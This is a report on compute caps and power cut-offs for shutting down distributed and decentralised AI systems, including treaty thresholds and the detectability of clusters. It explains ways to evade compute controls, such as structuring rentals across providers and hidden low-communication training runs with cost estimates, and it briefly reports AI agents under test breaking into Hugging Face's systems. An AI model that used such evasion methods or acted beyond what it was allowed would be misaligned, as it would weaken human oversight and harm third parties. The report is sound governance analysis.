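# Compute caps and physical power cut-offs for shutting down decentralised AI systems

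## What has to be stopped, and why one switch is not enough

Compute caps and power cut-offs are two physical ways to keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system stoppable. A compute cap is a legal, contractual or built-in limit on how much computing power a training run, a cluster of machines, a customer or a chip may use. A power cut-off removes the electricity from the hardware, whatever the software on it is doing. Both matter most for AI systems that run on many machines, because nobody can turn such a system off from one place.

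### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. The final weights of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) range from 2.2 to 758 gigabytes, so the smallest fits on a phone and the largest on an external drive. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download them, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run them.

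Training produces the weights. Chips work through huge amounts of data and adjust these numbers a little at each step. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both use computing power, or "compute". Engineers count the total work in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and it relates to FLOP as a car's speed relates to the distance it has covered.

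Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for Grok 4 from xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). At full rated speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to do that many operations, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. In practice it would take longer, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed. The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

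The H100 is also used to compare clusters built from different chips. One "H100-equivalent" is the processing speed of one H100, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

Training needs a large number of chips working in step. Each group of chips processes its own slice of the data, then all the groups exchange results and update the weights together before continuing. One failed device can therefore stall the whole run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A conventional training run is easy to stop, even by accident, but it is also easy to restart from the last saved copy of the weights.

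Inference is much less demanding. A single copy of a model needs little more chip memory than it takes to hold the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the easiest way to run it is on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has a weight file of the same size (1.56 terabytes) and also runs on one eight-chip machine, as the cloud vendor Spheron shows in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

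That is the requirement for one copy, though, and one copy can serve only a limited number of people. A popular chatbot needs thousands of chips, and most of the world's AI compute is used for running models rather than training them. So closing the big sites could end a model's mass use but leave single copies running elsewhere.

### Four arrangements

The difficulty of stopping a system depends on where its machines are and who owns them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction between two terms that people in the field often blur. Distributed training takes place at several distant sites, coordinated by one central entity. Decentralised training uses compute provided by a community of contributors and has no central coordinator. The distinction also applies to running a model. A government or court can order the single owner of a distributed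 system to shut down every site, but nobody could carry out such an order for a decentralised system.

The simplest arrangement is one data centre. The largest known one is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, more than enough for a mid-sized city. SpaceXAI also owns the older Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies. So even when a misbehaving model runs in a single data centre, its developer is often a different company from the operator, which runs the hardware, and only the operator can physically cut the power.

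A single owner may also train a system across several sites. Microsoft has joined its "Fairwater" data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre-optic cable so that they can work on a single training job, and it plans to add more sites. Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it did this because no single place offers enough land and electricity. Kryś and colleagues expect the same shortage to lead other developers to spread their training across sites, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Cutting the power in Atlanta would probably stall a joint training job, but the chips in Wisconsin would still work, and Microsoft could use them for something else or resume the job on a smaller scale.

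The third arrangement is many owners without a coordinator, and the examples here only come close to it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections with at least 70 participants, none of whom needed approval to join. Up to 20 contributed at a time, each with eight or more high-end chips. Avraham and colleagues used less powerful hardware. They trained an 8.6-billion-weight model for 40 days on 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. A node is one self-contained set of chips within a larger network. Training continued as participants came and went (669 arrivals, 607 departures). Each participant held only a slice of the model, so none could have handed over or deleted the whole.

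Both projects still relied on central components. The Covenant run depended on a validator (a program that scored each contribution and chose which to include), Cloudflare's storage service and a blockchain. In the Agora run, a single "Authorizer" admitted every new node. If someone had shut it down, the existing nodes could presumably have continued for a while, but the network would have shrunk at the rate nodes were leaving. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised but that developers were aiming for it, and these two runs fit that description. They are also small by current standards. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

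The last case, and perhaps the hardest, is a private copy of a finished model that someone has downloaded. Kryś and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover it because it classifies ways to train a model. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user describes getting Kimi K3 to work on two machines with eight chips each. Such a system is self-hosted, meaning it runs on hardware its user controls, without the developer's involvement. The developer, Moonshot, has no account to suspend and may not know the copy exists.

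### Why compute became the point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware. It starts from the difficulty of controlling the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, so once they are published, others can copy them at almost no cost, and removing the original from its website doesn't remove the copies. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and while one person is using its capacity, nobody else can. The paper bases its argument on four properties of compute.

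Large concentrations of compute are detectable. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, drawing up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings the size of several football fields. Today's largest sites draw far more. Epoch AI's catalogue is decent evidence that such sites can be found, since its staff have covered 99 of them using satellite images and permits. However, finding a building does not reveal which models are running inside it.

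Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. There are refined ways to do this in software, but a power cut-off uses the crude way that Sastry and colleagues mention, which is to disconnect the chip from its network or its power supply.

Compute caps are possible only because compute can be measured. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, so a rule can set a numerical limit.

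Few companies supply AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that world AI compute passed that mark in January 2026, in a count covering chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But these suppliers are not all under one government. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, all on Huawei's own chips. A rule that works through American chip designers would not reach it.

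*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, concedes two weaknesses in the argument. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. On efficiency, the paper answers that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling continues to bring gains. This is persuasive if the concern is always the best model in existence, but it helps much less if the concern is a fixed level of danger, because training a model at that level takes less compute every year.

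A further problem for shutdown is that compute is detectable mainly in large clusters. A standard machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Colossus 2 draws, which is too little for a satellite to detect. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that decentralised training might undermine detectability, and they recommended exempting small-scale compute from such controls, partly to protect privacy. The chips in a private machine are still excludable, but somebody has to find the machine before they can unplug it.

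### What "shutting down" can mean

"There's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, and a shutdown could also have more than one purpose.

The most modest goal is to end a process, which leaves the model's weights in place. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, has a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using other software) or a customer's entire account. OpenAI did the same on a larger scale when it paused its frontier training in September 2026. Training resumed on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

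Withdrawing a model means making sure that nobody can run it again. A developer that has kept the weights private can do this by ending access to the model and deleting the weights, provided nobody has stolen a copy. Withdrawing an open-weight model is close to impossible, because the developer can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies other people already have.

A third possibility is to disable the hardware by switching off servers or cutting their electricity. Some proposals would build on existing chip technology to make chips that work only with a valid licence. Disabling hardware stops every model running on it, including harmless ones, but does not affect copies elsewhere.

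None of these undoes what a system has already done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stopping the agents could prevent further damage, but the consequences of the break-in had to be repaired separately. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, stopping the agents at that point could have prevented the breach, which even a more thorough stop afterwards could not have undone.

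### What a cap and a cut-off each contribute

A compute cap limits where a system can run. Existing and proposed laws set caps at several different levels. Suppose a model needs ten thousand chips, and the law lets only registered sites assemble that many. The authorities then have a list of places where the model could be, so they don't have to search for them. But the cap alone will not stop a model that goes wrong at a registered site.

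A power cut-off stops the system at a known site, even if the software resists or the operator has lost control of it. The cut-off must also cover backup power, meaning the batteries, generators and on-site plants that would otherwise keep the machines running. It can be used only where the site's location is known, and the compute cap is meant to provide that information.

The pairing suits the one-site and one-owner cases fairly well but fits the other two badly. A cap aimed at training clusters would not cover the eight-chip machine that runs Kimi K3, and a cap low enough to cover it would also cover a great many universities and ordinary businesses. Networks with many owners routinely lose some nodes. When Avraham and colleagues tested their method on smaller models, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in the regular averaging of weights, and it recovered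 fully after the system dropped the failed nodes. Cutting off a few participants would therefore achieve little. A cut-off would have to reach most of them faster than replacements could join.

Even at a single site, cutting the power leaves the weights on the disks. The shutdown lasts only as long as someone keeps the power off and nobody starts a second copy elsewhere.

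## Limits on how much computing may be used

A government that wants to cap computing power can limit the total computing used in a training run, the speed of a cluster, the number of chips someone may hold without registering them, or the amount of computing one customer may rent. It must separately decide what happens above the limit. Some proposals would ban anything that exceeds it, and others would require a licence. The main laws now in force only give the developer extra duties.

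### What a cap can measure

Most proposals cap the total compute of a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can calculate this total before starting, because training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is harder for a regulator to work out, because electricity meters show that chips are working but not which training run they are working on. The figure therefore mostly comes from the developer's own records.

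A cap on speed, in FLOP/s, applies to the cluster. The operator adds up the rated speeds of its chips, and an inspector can check the sum without knowing what the chips are doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a rule of this type. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a data centre had to report to the government if it could reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s and had networking of 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s have that speed. At 40% of it, they would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold for a single model. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

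Counting chips is simpler still. A rule can let anyone own a few chips and require anyone who owns more to register them. If the rule counts in H100-equivalents, owners cannot avoid it by buying fewer, faster chips.

Quotas limit how much computing each customer may use. Cloud providers already meter this use for billing, so they can also stop serving a customer who reaches the limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) describes a stricter version, in which the chip itself meters use and a licence runs out after a set amount of training or inference. If each licence covers only a small amount, the issuer can turn a model off by not renewing the licence.

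### How high to set the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numbers: *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's essay.

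| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

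The strictest ban would apply above 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, so the strictest ban would forbid developers from repeating work they have already done. The loosest would not have stopped any known training run by mid-2026, since the largest, for Grok 4, used about half that much computing.

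The gap comes partly from different aims. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself far beyond human ability. Aguirre concedes that only a quite low cap would prevent AI that is merely powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on legal liability and licensing to address that risk. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

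The 10²⁵ figure in the table is only an example. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a possible initial ceiling, above which a run would attract more scrutiny. Advocates have also changed the limits they propose. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper addressed to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, recommends a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the accompanying draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, would regulate everything from 10²¹. *A Narrow Path* later raised the ban threshold a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, presumably because dozens of models had passed the old limit by then. The threshold rose even as better algorithms were getting more ability out of each operation.

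### Thresholds that only trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act also has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this level poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Both laws allow developers to train models above these thresholds.

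Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend this lighter use of thresholds, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little are harmful. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly treats thresholds as a way to determine which models are subject to requirements such as reporting and evaluations.

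Mistakes matter less when a compute threshold is used as a filter than when it is used as a ban. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, whereas a ban would have prevented the model from being built. However, a filter is much less useful for shutting systems down. These laws give the authorities a developer's name and some documents, but they do not limit how many chips anyone may hold or require owners to keep them where an inspector can find them.

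### A ban with inspectors

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go furthest in that direction. They have drafted a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. They say the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

Their treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP without reporting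 it. The treaty also allows exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Older models have a separate rule because many already exceed the limit and nobody can recall the open-weight ones. People could keep using older models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

People could evade a limit on training runs by training in secret, so the treaty covers hardware too. Any group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and move them into declared facilities, and would have to update their register at least every 90 days. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors would then check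 that they stay off.

Chips count as a "group" if they are in the same place, if their machines are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The last condition would cover volunteer networks such as the one that trained Covenant-72B, even though its participants used ordinary internet connections.

The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training across several small sites, but it would also affect people who only run large models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,560. Any machine that can hold the whole model in its chips' memory is therefore over the limit, and its owner would have to move it to a declared facility. Keeping some of the weights in ordinary computer memory would avoid this, but the model would run much more slowly.

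Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. It may be hard to enforce, however. Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten studied this in more detail and largely agree. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a small building. In a test, one program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

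For small clusters, the authorities would depend on declarations, sales records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for more than 50,000 clusters just above the 16-chip limit.

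### How much sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 makes more sense next to the limit on training. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, in which every number takes up 16 binary digits. Sixteen of them reach 15,824 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If a training run uses 40% of that, which is realistic, the chips do 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and reaching the banned level takes

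10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5 years.

In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less exact but twice as fast, a banned run takes two and a half years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and get two years. On the same assumptions, the chips reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in 7.3 days. An undeclared cluster could therefore easily do a run that should have had inspectors, but on these estimates a banned run would take it two years or more.

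A ban with a lower threshold would require the authorities to watch smaller clusters. A developer needs about 325 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within three months in 16-bit arithmetic. These draw around 400 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches work well. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time needs 325,000 H100s, which only the very largest sites have.

### Rented computing

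If somebody rents 325 chips for three months, a register of chip owners would show only the cloud provider. Several researchers therefore want providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to keep records and report large jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, credits the idea of making this compulsory in the United States to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only *A Narrow Path* and Al Ramiah and colleagues' framework include customer identification at compute providers.

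Identification is supposed to prevent compute structuring, which means splitting a job into parts that each stay below a reporting limit. The term comes from banking, where it means splitting up a cash deposit for the same reason. Suppose providers must report anyone who rents more than 100 H100s. A customer who needs 325 can look like an ordinary mid-sized customer to each of five providers by renting 65 from each, training a copy of the model at each one on different data, and combining the results from time to time.

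Splitting a training run among several providers does not legally evade a cap on total FLOP, because the total stays the same. It helps the customer only because providers are the outsiders best placed to notice a breach, and each sees only part of the work. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a provider could look at how much data a customer's machines exchange with outside addresses, but the pattern would be hard to interpret unless providers shared information with each other. The traffic can also be infrequent. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet combined their results only once every 38 minutes, and a customer trying to avoid detection could lengthen or vary the interval.

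Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification was too slow to keep up with this risk. In September 2026, Ansari described researchers as still arguing for compulsory identification. The big AI providers give each customer an authenticated account and log the customer's requests, and Anthropic asks for identity documents in certain circumstances. Ansari considers that these practices fall short of the full checks a regulator would want.

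Quotas are more developed, at least for models used over the internet. OpenAI limits how many requests and how much text each organisation can send to each model per minute and per day. Anthropic and Google have similar limits. The companies presumably set them to share out capacity, but a regulator could use the same mechanism, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. A user can easily weaken the limits by opening many accounts. Ansari rates them as adequate against two of the six relevant combinations of attacker and skill level, and partly effective against the other four.

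### Marketplaces without an operator

A decentralised compute marketplace lets owners rent their machines to strangers, with software doing most of what a cloud company's staff would do. This software could apply a quota at three points.

A marketplace where owners list machines for rent could refuse very large ones, but this would not cap a buyer's total computing power, because the buyer could still rent a hundred small machines.

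Next, the software matches the buyer with a machine. At this step, it could add up everything the buyer is already renting and block any rental that would exceed a limit. That would work much better, provided the marketplace can identify its buyers. If accounts are free and anonymous, a buyer who reaches the limit can open another one.

Payment is the most promising point at which to apply a limit. Marketplaces of this kind can use a payment contract, a program that holds the buyer's money and releases it to the owner as the machine does its work. The contract has to track rented time anyway, so it could stop at a fixed number of chip-hours. One H100 at 40% of its rated speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so a quota of 7,000 chip-hours would allow about 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The buyer could still pay the owner privately,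 though both would lose the contract's protection. They could also move to a copy of the marketplace software with the quota removed.

This assumes that somebody can put the quota into the software. If the marketplace has an administrator who can change the contract, a government can order the administrator to add the quota. If nobody can change the contract, the quota must be included from the start, and the people who build such marketplaces have little reason to do that.

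Compute caps on decentralised AI systems are mostly theoretical for now. The quotas Ansari documents all apply to services run by a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue of policies from the eight proposals does not include quotas in decentralised marketplaces.

### Better algorithms

The most serious objection to any fixed threshold is that it becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and is therefore illegal under their treaty, would take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years, and nobody would have to report it. The 16-chip limit would weaken at the same rate. After three years, sixteen H100s could produce the equivalent of today's banned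 model in about ten weeks instead of five years.

Progress may also come in jumps. By the study's estimate, the transformer design used in nearly all current language models cut the necessary compute by a factor of seven on its own, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

Proponents know about these problems and have several answers. One is to set the cap low from the start, which helps for a few years at most. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives progress before the treaty takes effect as one reason for its choice of numbers.

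Another answer is to keep revising the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts do this regularly, by giving new models a broad set of tests and lowering the threshold whenever one matches an earlier model's performance with less compute. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if security required it, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it. Heim and Koessler add that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

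Revising the threshold is easier than enforcing it, however. Every reduction brings smaller clusters under the rule, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips. If the threshold has to fall threefold each year, a rule that starts with clusters of 10,000 chips, which satellites can find, has to cover clusters of 100 about four years later, and those fit in a container.

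For this reason Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. Their proposed treaty covers work on more efficient training methods, faster AI chips, and decentralised training that could take place outside monitored facilities. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The restriction follows from their argument, since a cap on compute alone does not limit the other source of progress. But it would also limit what scientists may study, and verifying it would involve interviews and informants as well as counting chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that AI able to do much of this research itself could speed up the search for better algorithms. In that case, knowing who the human experts are would help much less.

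Aguirre is more resigned, accepting that caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and that better algorithms may make them largely irrelevant. Aguirre argues for caps because they would gain valuable time. That seems the most one can expect from a cap meant to keep AI systems stoppable, unless research into better algorithms stops too.

### Running a model instead of training it

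The other main objection is that a cap on training does not limit inference. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, and it becomes more useful when other software lets it act on its own. Ansari gives the example of an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses a lot of computing for each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one accounts for this. A developer can also stay under a training threshold by building on an existing model.

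Scher and colleagues reply that a training cap is enough if it comes before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because governments then don't have to control how people run models. They admit that once such a model exists, governments would have to control that as well, by more invasive means. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date too, since the break-in at Hugging Face shows that running an existing model can do real damage, even if it falls far short of the catastrophe they have in mind.

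Aguirre proposes limits on both the compute used to train an AI system and the speed at which it runs. The training limit counts all the compute that contributed to a model's output, including the compute used to train any larger model that helped to train it, so building on an existing model does not reset the count. The speed limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is high enough for one system to use about 100,000 H100s at once. It might prevent a superintelligence from thinking extremely fast, but it would not affect a small group of agents breaking into a website.

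Limits on individual customers can be much tighter, but they work only where a provider can apply them. Ansari bases the ratings on commercial services and treats models on private hardware as a gap in coverage. The user who got Kimi K3 to work on sixteen H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, has no provider. Those chips run at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a sixth of the speed at which *A Narrow Path* would require a licence. They are also exactly at Scher and colleagues' speed limit, so of all the limits in these four proposals, only the one on memory would cover them.

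## Splitting a training run among small sites

A developer who trained a banned model across several small sites would break Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty even if no site exceeded the 16-chip limit, but the authorities might never notice. This hardly mattered a few years ago, because chips connected over the ordinary internet would have spent nearly all their time waiting for data from each other. Newer training methods have removed most of that waiting.

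### Training with little communication

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, so the chips work for 4 of every 64 seconds, or about 6% of the time. If they exchange results only once every 500 steps, they work for 2,000 of every 2,060 seconds, or 97% of the time.

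The catch is that copies of a model drift apart when they train separately, and merging them carelessly gives a worse model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to merge them that works well. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, which proceeds in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, where H might be 500. Site number i ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
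3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, θᵢ − θ, and sends out this update.
4. The system averages the updates. With k sites, the average is (1/k) × Σ(θᵢ − θ).
5. The shared weights move in the direction of the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds. All sites copy the new weights and start again.

The momentum in the last step matters. When Douillard and colleagues left it out and simply averaged the copies, the results were poor.

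Their main test used eight workers and a model with 150 million weights. With H set to 500, the model predicted text slightly better than one trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data, and the workers communicated 500 times less. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. However, the largest model they tried had 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

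Later versions also shrink the updates. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while the chips keep training. Together with rounding each number to 4 bits, this cuts the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B made their updates 146 times smaller. Out of every 4,096 changes to the weights, each participant sent only the 64 largest, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder to add to its next update.

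Ordinary internet connections were fast enough to train a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. The chips were therefore busy about 94.5% of the time. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, which trained a model one-seventh the size, each exchange took more than 8 minutes.

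### What a hidden run would cost

Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) estimated what a well-funded developer could do with these methods while hiding from the authorities. The scenario limits each site, or node, to the computing speed of 16 H100s, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The nodes communicate at 100 megabits per second with a delay of a tenth of a second, and the run lasts no more than 740 days. The delay barely matters because sending an update takes far longer.

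The 740 days come from a formula for the longest run worth doing. When chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started earlier. If g is the factor by which each of these grows in a year, the limit in years is

T = 1 ÷ (ln g_chips + ln g_algorithms + ln g_spending).

At current rates (1.37, 3 and 3.5), this gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress to 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03, which gives just over two years. So a treaty that slowed AI research would also make long secret runs more worthwhile.

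Rahman then discounts the work the chips do, because training at scattered sites is less efficient than training in one place:

effective compute = operations performed × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first factor, η_H, accounts for the drift between exchanges. It equals 1 − α log₁₀ H, and α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion weights, α is about 0.05, so exchanging updates every 50 steps (H = 50) gives a factor of 0.91. Compressing the updates has very little effect. Rahman sets η_comp at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the Covenant-72B results.

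The biggest loss usually comes from averaging many copies, which the factor η_rep represents. Two copies trained on different text may each find a good solution, but their average can be worse than either. In Rahman's cases, η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. It falls as the number of copies grows and rises as the model gets larger.

The last factor, η_act, applies only when a model is too big for one node. The developer can then split its layers across nodes, which is called pipeline parallelism. The nodes have to send each other intermediate results throughout training, and compressing these results makes them less accurate.

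A further adjustment, χ, accounts for a poor balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. The ideal balance depends on the amount of compute. A small node may not have enough memory for the ideal number of weights, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more text, and each operation improves the model less. Multiplying effective compute by χ gives the amount of compute that would produce an equally good model in a single data centre with the ideal balance.

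The simplest case has two nodes with 16 H100s each. In 8-bit arithmetic, a node is rated at 3.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Rahman's totals imply that the chips reach about 40% of that. In 740 days, or 6.4 × 10⁷ seconds, the two nodes perform

2 × 3.17 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 6.4 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Here η is 0.80, which reduces the total to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and χ is 0.98, which barely changes it. The run passes the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 19 months. The chips cost $800,000, and Rahman roughly doubles this to cover servers and networking, for a total of $1.6 million.

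One such node would reach the limit by itself in about two and a half years, so this is not a large new weakness in the treaty. Distributed training makes a bigger difference with dozens or hundreds of nodes.

| Target | Nodes | Chips | η | χ | Equivalent well-proportioned training | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (treaty ban) | 2 | 32 H100 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
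| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | 544 GH200 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 GH200 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California threshold) | 4,706 | 75,296 H100 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

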